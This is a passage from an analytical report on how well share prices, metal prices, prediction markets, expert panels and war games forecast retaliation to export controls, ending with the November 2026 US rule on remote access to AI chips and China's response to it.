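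The list of events also leaves out the controls of 4 April 2025, which stopped several car plants. They came two days after President Trump's worldwide tariffs, and it would be very hard to separate their effects on share prices. The tiny first-day figure of 0.13 points is the least affected by these problems.

### October 2025

China's October package and the American response gave investors three weeks of dramatic news.

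| Date | News | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October | China announces its new export controls | −0.3% |
| 10 October | Trump threatens a "massive increase" in tariffs | −2.7% |
| 13 October | Markets reopen after Trump posts "Don't worry about China" | +1.6% |
| 27 October | Markets reopen after negotiators report a framework for a deal | +1.2% |
| 30 October | Trump and Xi agree the truce | −1.0% |

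Prices showed no sign of the Chinese announcement beforehand. The index had set a record the day before, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 10/9/2025* (2025). It hardly moved after the announcement, and RTHK's *Wall Street stocks slip as US investors consolidate* (2025) described a day without any "sentiment-swaying catalysts".

Shares in USA Rare Earth rose by about 15% and those in MP Materials by nearly 3%, according to Firstpost. Kimball, in *China's rare earth crackdown sends US miner stocks soaring*, links the gains to speculation that Washington would invest more in American mines. So some investors quickly saw who would benefit from China's rare-earth controls, but the wider market showed no sign of expecting an angry American response or serious harm to manufacturers.

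That response arrived the next morning. Kim reports that shares had been heading for a slight gain until Trump's post. By the close, about six in seven companies in the index had fallen. One strategist said the post came "out of nowhere", according to RTHK (2025), which also reported a 6.3% fall in the main index of chip shares. If chip shares normally move 1.5 times as much as the market, about 4 percentage points of that fall reflected the wider market's drop and only about 2 were specific to chips. Existing worries that shares, especially in AI, had become too expensive may also have made the whole drop larger.

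Shares rallied on Monday after Trump's reassurance (Fortune, 2025) and by the close had recovered more than half of Friday's loss. Chip shares gained nearly 5%, but Bloomberg Government's *Stock Buyers Drive Biggest S&P 500 Rally Since May* (2025) notes that OpenAI also announced a large order with the chipmaker Broadcom that day. The S&P 500 was at a new record by 24 October, and The Standard's *Wall St scales fresh highs on tech earnings US China trade optimism* reports another on the 27th.

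The recovery doesn't prove that investors overreacted on 10 October, because a single episode can't show whether they overestimated the risk of a trade war. Suppose a full trade war would cut share values by 15%. A 2.7% fall then means that investors raised its probability by 18 percentage points (2.7 ÷ 15). If that estimate was right, there would still be no trade war about four times in five, and shares would recover each time.

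Analysts who expected a retreat had no clear advantage over the market. On 15 October, *Don't Panic—Yet* (2025), by the consultancy BRG, predicted that escalation would stay "bounded" and said that a meeting between Trump and Xi could offer a way out. The forecast was correct, but it gave no probability and came two days after shares had begun to recover.

An event study that relies on a single date can mislead. Shares fell by 1% on 30 October 2025, the day of the truce. Investors had already priced in much of the good news during the previous week, and Meta and Microsoft fell sharply that day after their results, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 10/30/2025* (2025). An event study centred on that day might therefore wrongly suggest that the truce was bad for business.

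### Metal prices as forecasts

A metal's price should be a more direct forecast of a shortage than a manufacturer's share price, because traders can store metal. Suppose a metal costs $100 a kilogram, and traders see a 40% chance that a control will raise the price to $300 within six months. Otherwise it will stay at $100. The expected price is

0.4 × $300 + 0.6 × $100 = $180.

If storage and interest cost $10, traders will keep buying until today's price reaches about $170. The price therefore jumps before any control exists, and the traders' stocks reduce the later shortage.

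Yttrium buyers seem not to have weighed the risk of a price spike. A few months before the controls, yttrium cost only about $8 a kilogram. The foreign price later rose more than a hundredfold, so even a 5% chance of that rise would have justified paying several times as much. Storing a few years' supply would have cost most users very little. They may not have known how much they depended on yttrium, since it was often in a coating that another company applied.

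Once a control is in force, the gap between Chinese and foreign prices is a useful measure of how tightly it restricts trade. Under free trade, traders could buy in China and sell in Europe until the two prices differed by little more than transport costs and taxes. Wachtmeister compared prices in both markets and found that European prices had risen by 365% for gallium, 400% for germanium and 437% for antimony by late 2025.

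The gap between foreign and Chinese prices also reflects what traders expect. A European trader who expected Chinese gallium to flow freely again within months would sell stocks now, before the price collapsed, and those sales would push the price down. Wachtmeister expected the truce to ease access if it held. The truce held, but a year later gallium still cost twelve times as much abroad as in China, so the high price was a better guide than Wachtmeister's forecast. Wachtmeister also suggests that China might want the gap to last because cheap materials at home and expensive ones abroad encourage manufacturers to produce in China.

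Official announcement dates can be poor reference points for studying these prices. Wachtmeister found that some countries, notably the United States and the Netherlands, were completely cut off in practice before any official ban. In other cases, the notice period gave buyers time to stock up. China announced export licence requirements for gallium and germanium on 3 July 2023 and applied them from 1 August. A buyer who normally takes 10 tonnes a month might take 20 in July and none in August. August trade would then collapse even if China approved every licence.

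Thin trading makes the quoted prices even less reliable. In a market where only a few tonnes change hands each month, one desperate buyer can set the published price while most customers pay less under older contracts. This may partly explain why gallium prices rose so much more in Rotterdam than in American import data. Prices in such markets may also disproportionately reflect the views of the most worried traders, because those who expect a shortage can buy and store metal, while those who think the price is too high can sell only the metal they already own.

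### What traders cannot know or use

Share prices reflect a piece of information only if someone who has it can trade on it. A purchasing manager who discovers that a brake controller depends on one diode from Dongguan may not legally trade the carmaker's shares on that knowledge. Outside investors can buy databases of supply links, but these draw on public filings and news reports and rarely cover individual parts. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which the shares of linked companies moved one after the other, so investors can be slow to act even on links they could know about. Many small suppliers, which are often the first to run out of material, are not publicly traded.

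A steady share price is weak evidence that a large company's supplies are safe. If a shortage closes one of a carmaker's twenty plants for a month, the effect on its share price may be too small to distinguish from ordinary movements. Investors can correctly ignore the loss even when the town around the plant suffers badly.

Political decisions are harder still for markets to predict, because often only a few people know of them in advance. The Dutch order against Nexperia stayed secret for twelve days. Trump's 10 October post needed no preparation that traders could have noticed. Markets did well when the political decision was already public and the remaining question was commercial, such as how much Oclaro depended on ZTE.

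Politicians also watch markets, so a sound warning can look like a false alarm if they act on it. Trump reassured investors two days after the October fall. Nobody outside the White House knows whether the fall prompted his change of tone, but if it did, investors' fear of a trade war helped to prevent one, and the later recovery is a poor test of whether that fear was justified.

The greatest drawback of share prices for a forecaster is that they don't separate the chance of retaliation from its cost. A 3% fall could reflect a 10% chance of losing 30% or a 60% chance of losing 5%. A prediction market pays out if one stated event happens, so it at least prices the probability alone.

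## How accurate are crowd forecasts and expert panels, and what do scenario exercises add?

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%, regardless of how much harm the event would do. Forecasting platforms get a similar figure without money by combining the probabilities their members submit. Either method could in principle estimate the chance of retaliation, but in practice the result depends heavily on the exact wording of the question and how many people answer it.

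### Four questions about the same controls

In 2025 traders could bet on whether China would officially lift or reduce any of its 4 April rare earth controls between 23 July and 31 December. According to Struct, a website that tracks such trades, 640 traders took part and the volume was about $410,000. In the last recorded trades, a "Yes" share cost 99 cents.

Yet China still required licences for the seven rare earths at the end of 2025. The two facts are consistent because the market's rules required China to reduce only one restriction, and an official decision counted even if it took effect after the deadline. Under the rules, the US government was also the main source of evidence, so an American announcement that China had eased its controls could have settled the market before any factory received more rare earths.

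Slightly different questions about the same controls had very different answers:

| Question, with a deadline of 31 December 2025 | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will China lift, remove or reduce any of the April restrictions? | Traders put yes at 99% |
| Will China stop requiring licences for the seven rare earths? | No |
| Will China's total rare earth exports recover from their spring fall? | Yes |
| Will its yttrium exports to the United States recover? | No |

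A company that coats turbine blades needed the answer to the last question, and it would have been badly prepared if it had taken the 99-cent price as good news.

Deadlines cause similar problems. The Good Judgment Open question *Before 10 November 2023, will the US impose new export restrictions* concerned the A800, a chip that Nvidia sold in China. The crowd gave new restrictions a 10% chance. Washington published tighter chip controls on 17 October, but the question counted a rule only once it took effect, so it closed as "No". The forecast received an excellent Brier score of 0.01, which the crowd could have earned whether or not it anticipated the October rules.

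A question can also be about the wrong policy tool. Manifold's *In 2024, will China introduce new export tariffs on rare earth elements?*, a play-money market, closed as "No". China was using licences and bans that year, so the result is weak evidence of its willingness to restrict minerals. Manifold's question on whether China would reinstate its limits on gallium and germanium was better, but the rules excluded licensing decisions about single firms and routine delays unless there was evidence of a broader shift. Those exclusions are sensible for a market that needs a clear answer, but they omit much of the slow licensing that China can use to retaliate without announcing anything. If the evidence stayed unclear, the market would close without a result, so the record would exclude the hardest cases.

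### Small crowds

Metaculus' *By Dec 31, 2030, will China impose new export controls* (2025) covers controls on at least one mineral used in chips other than gallium and germanium. In November 2025 the forecast was 78.5%, based on only two people. If the figure is a simple average, their forecasts could have been close, such as 78% and 79%, or far apart, such as 60% and 97%.

The forecast also looks low. Spread evenly over the five and a quarter years between the opening of the question and its deadline, it implies a chance of about 25% a year:

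1 − 0.75^5.25 ≈ 0.78.

China had introduced new mineral controls in each of the previous three years. A larger crowd would probably have included someone who pointed this out. China announced controls on five more rare earths the day after the question opened. It later suspended them, and it is debatable whether they would count as chip minerals.

Traders put more money into dramatic subjects. Struct listed a volume of $73.2 million for a market on whether China would invade Taiwan by the end of 2026, about 180 times the rare earth market's $410,000. Larger sums don't guarantee accuracy, but they give people a reason to do research. Few people have much to gain from researching antimony licences to trade in a market as small as the rare earth one.

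### What the RAND archive shows

The RAND Forecasting Initiative has closed, but it left a public archive of 298 scored questions. It began as Foretell, a platform run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and 3,433 people took part over its lifetime, including analysts, specialists and members of the public. Eight of the scored questions were about chip controls and the chip trade, and they provide a small test of the crowd's accuracy. Between 62 and 118 people answered each one.

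Most of these questions had more than two possible answers. To score them, one can add the squared gaps for all the answers and halve the total, so that a yes-or-no question gets the same score as before. For example, the crowd gave a 64% chance that none of five leading Chinese chipmakers would face new US controls in 2021, 21% that one would, and 15% that two or more would. None did, so the score is

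½ × [(0.64 − 1)² + 0.21² + 0.15²] ≈ 0.10.

The table uses the crowd's last forecast before each question closed. The final column shows the score of someone who gave every answer the same chance.

| Question and outcome | Chance the crowd gave to the outcome | Brier score | Score for equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lists the chipmaker SMIC by 14 October 2020: no | 82% | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| New US controls on five other chipmakers in 2021: none | 64% | 0.10 | 0.33 |
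| Allies join the US chip controls by 31 March 2023: Japan and the Netherlands did, South Korea and others did not | 51%, 12%, 88%, 92% | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| US chip exports to China, first half of 2021: over $5.7 billion | 11% | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Top toolmakers' share of revenue from China, 2021: 25–30% | 44% | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| US chip exports to China, 2022: $8.5–10 billion | 71% | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment, 2022: $35–45 billion | 53% | 0.15 | 0.40 |
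| Chinese chip imports, 2022: over $410 billion | 36% | 0.31 | 0.40 |

The crowd's average is 0.20, against 0.35 for equal chances. It clearly knew something, but eight questions are too few to say how much.

The timing of the last forecast explains part of the variation. *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports of semiconductor chips* (2020) covered the first half of 2021 and closed on 1 March that year, when forecasters had hardly any data for the period. The 2021 version, about exports in 2022, stayed open until 1 January 2023, when most of the year's trade figures were out. The score improved from 0.51 to 0.06. The initiative's questions on Chinese equipment imports (2021) and Chinese chip imports (2021) stayed open just as long, but the crowd still slightly preferred the wrong range for chip imports.

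In its two worst trade forecasts, the crowd expected too little trade. These errors resemble the overestimates of the damage to Germany and Russia, but strong pandemic demand for electronics could also explain the one about 2021.

Government decisions were sometimes easier to forecast, at least as measured by scores. In *Will the United States add SMIC to the Entity List* (2020), the crowd gave a listing an 18% chance and scored well because the deadline was only four weeks away. Washington listed the company two months after the question closed. The crowd also correctly expected no new measures in the initiative's 2020 question about five other chipmakers.

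The crowd's worst political forecast was on whether allies would join the American chip controls (*Will any of the following countries announce on or before 31 March*, 2023). On 6 March, it put the chance at 57% for Japan and 58% for the Netherlands, according to *Will U.S. allies go along with new export controls on China?* (Frick, 2023). By the end of the month, its forecast for the Netherlands had dropped to 12%, and its score had worsened from a possible 0.11 to 0.26. Kevin Wolf, an export control specialist at CSET, had told Frick that a public agreement by both countries was highly probable.

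It is unclear why the crowd changed its mind. One forecaster had noted that new controls would need months of legal preparation, so others may have confused announcing controls with putting them into force. Some may have doubted that a Dutch announcement would count as joining the American ban, although the rules accepted partial measures.

This kind of mistake carries over into forecasts of retaliation. China announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium exports three days after the final Dutch rules of 2023. A forecaster who gave the Dutch step a 12% chance, and Chinese retaliation a 50% chance if it happened, would have given the sequence only a 6% chance.

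Three of the eight questions concern whether governments would impose or join restrictions. Four concern trade in chips and equipment, which mainly reflects first-order effects on China. Only *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing equipment producers* (2020) comes close to measuring a second-order effect, because the American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers were not the target of the controls. None of the eight concerns a Chinese countermeasure. The scores therefore mostly measure how well the crowd forecast the early part of a retaliation cascade, for which it had official announcements and regular trade statistics.

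Scores from other platforms don't show how accurate crowd forecasts about mineral controls are. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives an average Brier score of 0.127 for the community's forecasts on all subjects, but a separate analysis by Metaculus found a worse score, 0.207, for yes-or-no questions about AI. The platform's overall score would have been a poor guide to its accuracy on AI, and could be just as poor a guide on mineral controls.

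Choosing forecasters by their track record helps accuracy. RAND gave its monthly priority topics to 50 members with strong records, and they consistently beat the wider crowd in 2024, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024). This is RAND's assessment of its own programme, but it suggests that the members' past accuracy was more than luck.

### A Delphi panel against a crowd

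In the Delphi method, a small group of experts give anonymous estimates with reasons, an organiser shows everyone the answers, and the experts revise their estimates over one or more further rounds. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that China can build a certain machine by next year at 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The expert at 60% explains that a Chinese factory is already testing one. In the next round the answers are 15%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 50%, so the middle estimate rises from 10% to 20%.

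Anonymous answers let a junior expert disagree with a famous one without embarrassment. But if the report about the factory was a false rumour, the process has made the group less accurate, even though its members now agree more closely.

RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compares the method with crowd forecasting. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and US export controls explicitly target them. The RAND Forecasting Initiative put two questions to its crowd and took forecasts until 30 November 2024:

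- Will a Chinese organisation produce immersion DUV machines, the older of the two advanced types, that can process at least 140 wafers an hour before 1 January 2026?
- Will a Chinese organisation produce or sell the more advanced EUV machines, able to process at least 90 wafers an hour, before 1 January 2030?

According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), the crowd and the Delphi panel identified similar factors, but the panel was slightly more accurate and put more emphasis on how little time China had.

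This is weak evidence for preferring Delphi panels, because the deadline for the EUV question is still three years away. Only the DUV question could have had an outcome by May 2026, when the report appeared. If the panel had forecast 3% and the crowd 8%, and no such machine existed by the deadline, the panel would have scored 0.0009 and the crowd 0.0064. A group that knew nothing about lithography could have beaten both by guessing 1%.

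The DUV question was probably not hard. By September 2025 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was reportedly testing a less advanced domestic immersion machine, with mass production planned for 2027 at the earliest. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* cites that report and uses the industry's history as a base rate. Getting from the founding of an American-led EUV consortium in 1997 to commercial production of 5-nanometre chips in 2020 took 23 years. The same interval leads to 2038 if China's effort began in 2015, or 2044 if it really began in 2021.

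A base rate from one successful programme is rough. China can copy a design that others have already proved, but it can't buy the best components. The milestone also differs from RAND's, since a machine could reach 90 wafers an hour years before anyone used it to make 5-nanometre chips profitably. AI Futures Project has a similar complaint about a Metaculus question on when China will make a "fully functional" EUV machine, because a single prototype might settle it many years before China could produce the machines in quantity.

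### AI forecasters

Language models could help with the shortage of forecasters. A model can read the news about a hundred obscure minerals and estimate the chance of a new control on each, which no volunteer is likely to do.

Developers often test these systems on past questions, so they have to keep articles that reveal the answer out of the model's input. One precaution is to supply only articles from at least a month before the outcome. In training, rewarding only correct answers makes the model's probabilities less reliable, because the reward is the same whether the model gives the correct answer a 60% or a 95% chance. Rewarding only a good Brier score leads the model to explore too little on hard questions.

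Manifold's question about rare earth tariffs was part of a 2024 contest between human and AI forecasters. AI models have improved so quickly since then that results from that year are a poor guide to what they can do now.

Even a very good model would have two limitations. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging a thousand of its answers is less useful than averaging the answers of a thousand different people. Public sources also contain little news about secret decisions, and a model relying on them would have had no information about the Dutch order against Nexperia while it was secret.

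### Connecting large questions to small ones

Policymakers usually want answers to broad questions, such as whether the American and Chinese economies are splitting apart, rather than whether chip exports will exceed $5.7 billion. Nobody can score a forecast on the broad question until someone defines what would count as a split.

The Kent Clark Center ran into this problem when it surveyed leading economists on statements about US chip controls. One statement was that the controls would "contribute substantially" to American technological dominance over ten years. Anil Kashyap of the University of Chicago replied that "substantial" was a high bar. Another concerned how historians would judge the effect of sanctions, export controls and tariffs on the median American. David Autor of MIT doubted that anyone could be certain even afterwards, because nobody can observe what would have happened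 without the policies.

The economists' reasons are more useful than a vote count. Several expected China to respond by investing in its own chip industry, and Iván Werning of MIT thought this made the controls' effect much less certain over ten years than in the short term. None of the published comments mentions mineral controls, though the statements didn't cover them.

CSET designed its Foretell method to connect such large questions to ones that a crowd can answer. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) uses the method to link forecasts of measurable trends to scenarios for 2025. According to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020), CSET wrote three scenarios. In one, the United States and China kept a tense balance between economic ties and security; in another, tensions eased as a global AI industry grew; in the third, globalisation broke down and AI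 became increasingly national. CSET staff then looked for earlier developments that would point towards each scenario, and for public data that would measure them.

One of the chip questions from the archive shows how such a chain could work:

1. **Scenario:** globalisation breaks down.
2. **Predictor:** the United States and China trade less advanced technology.
3. **Metric:** the value of US chip exports to China in the first half of 2021, according to United Nations trade data.
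4. **Forecast:** the crowd considers $4.5 to $5.1 billion the most likely range, with a 34% chance.

Analysts then have to reason back from the metric to the scenario. Suppose they start with a 30% chance of a breakdown. They think exports would fall sharply in 60% of cases if a breakdown were under way, and in 20% of cases otherwise. If exports do fall sharply, the chance of a breakdown rises to

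(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 56%.

The crowd forecasts only the exports. The analysts supply the 60% and 20%, and if those figures are wrong, the conclusion can be wrong even when the crowd's forecast is accurate. High exports can also be a sign that relations are getting worse, because Chinese companies that expect new controls may buy chips early. The actual exports, above $5.7 billion, may therefore be weaker evidence against a breakdown than they seem.

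The method can at least show why experts disagree, as in CSET's *Forecasting the Future of the DOD-Silicon Valley Relationship*, where Page and Aiken applied it to the Pentagon's dealings with technology companies. If two experts agree that falling trade would signal a breakdown but expect different trade figures, a crowd forecast of trade can help settle their argument. If they expect the same figures but still disagree about how likely a breakdown is, they disagree about what the figures imply, and a trade forecast won't help.

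The same approach would suit Chinese mineral controls. A crowd could forecast China's monthly yttrium exports to Japan or the gap between Chinese and foreign gallium prices. It would build a record of scored forecasts within months, without waiting for a complete cut-off.

### What scenario exercises add

A crowd can estimate the probability of an event only if somebody has thought of it. Before the Nexperia dispute, no public document mentioned the possibility that the company's Chinese plant would stop following instructions from its head office, so there was no question about it for a crowd to answer.

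War games are one way to find such possibilities. Teams play governments and companies, and each responds to the others' moves. Analysts also use the word more loosely, as when Trivium China "gamed out" China's next mineral controls with a points system and no players. In a game about Nexperia, the Dutch team might take powers over the company, and the Chinese team might block exports from Dongguan. If the Dutch team objected that its order allowed normal production, the player acting as the plant's manager might ask whose instructions to follow. A ministry that had heard that question in August 2025 could have looked for an answer before it acted.

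The results of a scenario exercise can't be turned into reliable probabilities. If the organisers ran the game ten times and the Chinese team blocked exports in seven of them, the 70% would apply only to those players and that starting position. The players probably wouldn't be Chinese officials, and they would lose nothing by closing a factory. If they all came from the same few institutes, the ten games would also be much less informative than ten independent cases. Players may retaliate more often than governments do, because a game in which nobody reacts is dull.

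*Beijing's critical raw material weapon* (Teer, 2026) describes a different kind of exercise, a workshop based on the Delphi method that the EU Institute for Security Studies held in December 2024. The 33 experts, officials and industry representatives discussed how to make Europe's supply of gallium, germanium and rare earths more secure. The title of the resulting paper, *Starting with the end in mind*, suggests that they worked backwards from the goal of making supply chains much less dependent on China by 2030.

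The organisers had chosen the right materials. Four months later, China began to restrict seven rare earths, and Teer reports that the country sharply reduced supplies to almost all others. The choice deserves only modest credit as a forecast, because China already controlled gallium and germanium, and rare earths were the best-known candidate for further controls. The workshop also planned over a much longer period than was available, and a refinery that opens in 2030 would be too late for a factory that runs out of magnets in May 2025.

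According to Teer, the damage that year still surprised many governments. China had added its controls gradually, and each step had caused little alarm in Europe. The workshop had identified a dangerous dependence, but this wasn't enough to make governments treat it as urgent.

Teer also suggests that China restricted supplies so widely because other countries could otherwise have passed materials and magnets on to American arms makers. A war game could bring out this reasoning well, whereas economic models usually take the choice between a narrow and a broad ban as given. A Chinese team that tried to punish only the Americans would see other teams reselling the materials, and would have to choose between a ban that was easy to evade and one that angered everybody.

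Teer's study describes possibilities that may matter later, such as China extending its controls to 11 more materials that it dominates, or withholding chemicals and silicon wafers that are on its list of more than 800 dual-use items. Teer proposes a new EU office that would run economic war games for company boards and policymakers. It would also write scenarios for five, ten and twenty years ahead, with early warning signs for each.

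A fair test of a scenario exercise is whether it drew attention to something specific that its participants had missed, such as a plant manager with two bosses, and whether anyone then checked it. Whether the scenario comes true is a poor measure of its value because, as Magistad (2023) writes in *Scenarios for Future US-China Competition*, people can shape the forces behind a bad future to avoid it.

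Forecasts and exercises work best together. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends using forecasting to supplement scenario planning, not replace it. An exercise can suggest what might happen, and a crowd can then estimate how likely each step is and revise its estimates as news arrives.

Forecasts for the most dangerous cases are still incomplete. Teer names a conflict over Taiwan as one event that might lead China to cut off critical minerals entirely, and describes the possible damage. By mid-2026, traders put the chance of an invasion by the end of the year at about 7%. RAND's *Deterring China from Attacking Taiwan* (2026), by Howard Shatz and Naoko Aoki, discusses whether economic pressure could help prevent one. But neither Teer nor the traders estimate how likely a complete cut-off would be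 after an invasion. A crowd could easily forecast that probability, but nobody could score the forecast unless an invasion happened.

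## What does this record imply for forecasting the fallout of AI chip controls?

Forecasts about the effects of tighter AI chip controls are easier to test than forecasts about Taiwan, because the United States tightened its controls on 16 November 2026. China threatened countermeasures the next day but had announced no new trade restriction in response by 5 December.

### The rule of November 2026

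Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them by the hour in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, as Stanciuc notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026). The chips stayed there, and only the results of the computing went to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network fell outside its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

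The new rule narrows that gap. BIS (2026) gave its aim as bringing the limits on remote use into line with those on physical shipments, and added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the text. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two main licence requirements, both in force since 19 November:

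- **Remote computing.** A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing large-scale computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- **Five countries.** Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the final user is, unless that user belongs to a company headquartered in the United States. The exporter must report the exempt shipments.

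"Large-scale" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800. The threshold is therefore about

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

Companies train leading AI models on many thousands of such chips, so the rule covers any serious training project. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a large customer's work between several small sites.

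Data centres that already served Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The bureau is accepting public comments until 19 January. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. Stan adds that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence rules or Entity List designations.

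### How much computing power is at stake?

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October how much computing power China can use from chips at home and chips rented abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) gives the total as the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s now, including about 1 million rented abroad, and 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. Smuggled chips would provide another 7% by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

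These figures allow a rough calculation of what the rule could take away, if China finds no replacement:

| Outcome | Chinese computing power at the end of 2027 | Change from forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The rule has no effect | 8.8 million | – |
| Rented computing stays at today's level | 7.0 million | −20% |
| Rented computing ends | 6.0 million | −32% |
| Rented computing ends and smuggled chips disappear too | 5.4 million | −39% |

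China has more computing power than it does today even in the last row, which is unrealistic because smuggled chips already in the country would keep working. The main direct effect would be slower growth. But the loss would fall on the most ambitious projects, because Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

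The smuggling figure, 7% of 8.8 million or about 620,000 H100-equivalents, may be too low. The research group Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 had already been smuggled by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total at that time, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million (Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) explains the method). Trade statistics also suggest large hidden flows. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* presents its total as reliable only to within an order of magnitude, because rental and smuggling are hard to observe.

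This uncertainty also affects any forecast of retaliation. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that China's response would depend on how much the American measures hurt Chinese interests, especially companies. Outsiders can't measure that harm well, and the Chinese government may not know the extent of the smuggling either.

### Why the cost to Chinese output looks tiny

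Measured as a share of national output, the direct cost to China is probably below 0.1% at first. Suppose Chinese companies lose all the computing power they rent abroad today, and replacing it costs them an extra $1 an hour for each H100-equivalent. The yearly cost is

1,000,000 × 8,760 hours × $1 ≈ $8.8 billion,

or about 0.04% of an economy of roughly $20 trillion. For the 2.8 million H100-equivalents forecast for the end of 2027, the same calculation gives 0.12%. The $1 is an assumption, and doubling it would double the result.

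The calculation also assumes that replacements exist at some price. Feith, in a Hudson Institute paper, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. ServerNews reports Epoch AI's view that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory is the main obstacle to producing more. If companies can't replace the rented chips, they lose the models they would have trained, and today's GDP includes little of their value.

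The effect of chip controls looks much larger when measured by relative power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects that strong enforcement against remote access and smuggling, combined with ending licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, would widen the American lead in computing power in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the lead would be 17 times if China struggles to expand its own chip production and 5 times if it succeeds. A government that treats AI as a national security matter is likely to respond to the 2027 doubling, and much less likely to respond to a loss of 0.04% of GDP.

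A GDP figure for China also leaves out the effects on other countries. The first reported losses from the rule were in Southeast Asia, and they came before any Chinese retaliation.

### China's response so far

On 17 November, China's commerce ministry asked for consultation and said it would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on going its own way, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" the same day without attaching that condition, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that week.

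China could then have retaliated without announcing anything new, by letting its suspension of the 2024 ban on mineral exports to the United States end as scheduled on 27 November. Instead, the ministry extended the suspension on 24 November.

Reports differ on the new expiry date. The Straits Times wrote that the extension aligned the suspension with other parts of the truce that expire on 10 January. The ministry's notice, reprinted in 新华网's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》第二款暂停实施* (2026), gives the period as 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027. The 17-day difference matters for a forecast because, if tariff relief and the pause on China's October 2025 rare earth rules both ended on 10 January, the mineral suspension would still be in force, and China could use its approaching expiry as a further threat.

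The new suspension is also much shorter than the first, which ran for a year. Global Times quotes Zhou as calling the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". The extension also means that China must decide again within two months.

Analysts explain the restraint in several ways, and their explanations lead to different forecasts:

- **China is waiting for enforcement.** Zhou said Beijing was showing patience while Washington decided what it wanted. On this reading, the risk of retaliation rises around 17 February, when existing data centres need licences.
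- **China is keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce.** Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thinks Beijing has kept a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next chip measure goes further. A forecaster who accepts this should watch for new American rules and expect China to respond first with measures against technology companies.
- **Xi wants stability at home.** A major Communist Party leadership congress is due in 2027, and Xi has reason to avoid a trade war before then. This would favour restraint for most of the coming year.

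Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suggested that China had probably planned the extension in advance but may have announced it a few days early as a message to Trump. If he is right, the timing is evidence about the leaders' relationship, but the extension itself is weaker evidence of China's reaction to the chip rule. China's large order for Boeing aircraft the same day is similarly ambiguous, because it had promised such purchases in May.

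Zhao's explanation fits the record of the truce best. China answered the Pentagon's company list in June 2026 with bans on individual firms. In August it announced tighter export controls on drones, a security review of imported printers and copiers, and countermeasures against six US entities, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). Neither response ended the truce. But all three explanations could be true at once, and the extension alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

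### How retaliation could reach AI hardware

Retaliation could affect the supply of AI hardware through minerals, action against chip companies, or the countries that host data centres. The table combines the latest figures with the outcomes of earlier controls.

| Exposed supply | Concentration | Stocks | Time to substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | China makes 99% of primary low-purity gallium | About two months' use among US consumers at the end of 2025 | Within months by rerouting if China cuts off only the US; years for new production |
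| Yttrium for coatings in chipmaking machines | Other suppliers replaced only about a fifth of what China withheld from Japan | North American coating firms ran short after about ten months | Most new projects add no supply before 2027 or 2028 |
| Rare earths for magnets | China dominates refining | Two to six months, according to press reports | Roughly two to five years for new supply |
| US chips that Chinese companies buy | Huawei makes 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the US | Not public | Years at full scale |
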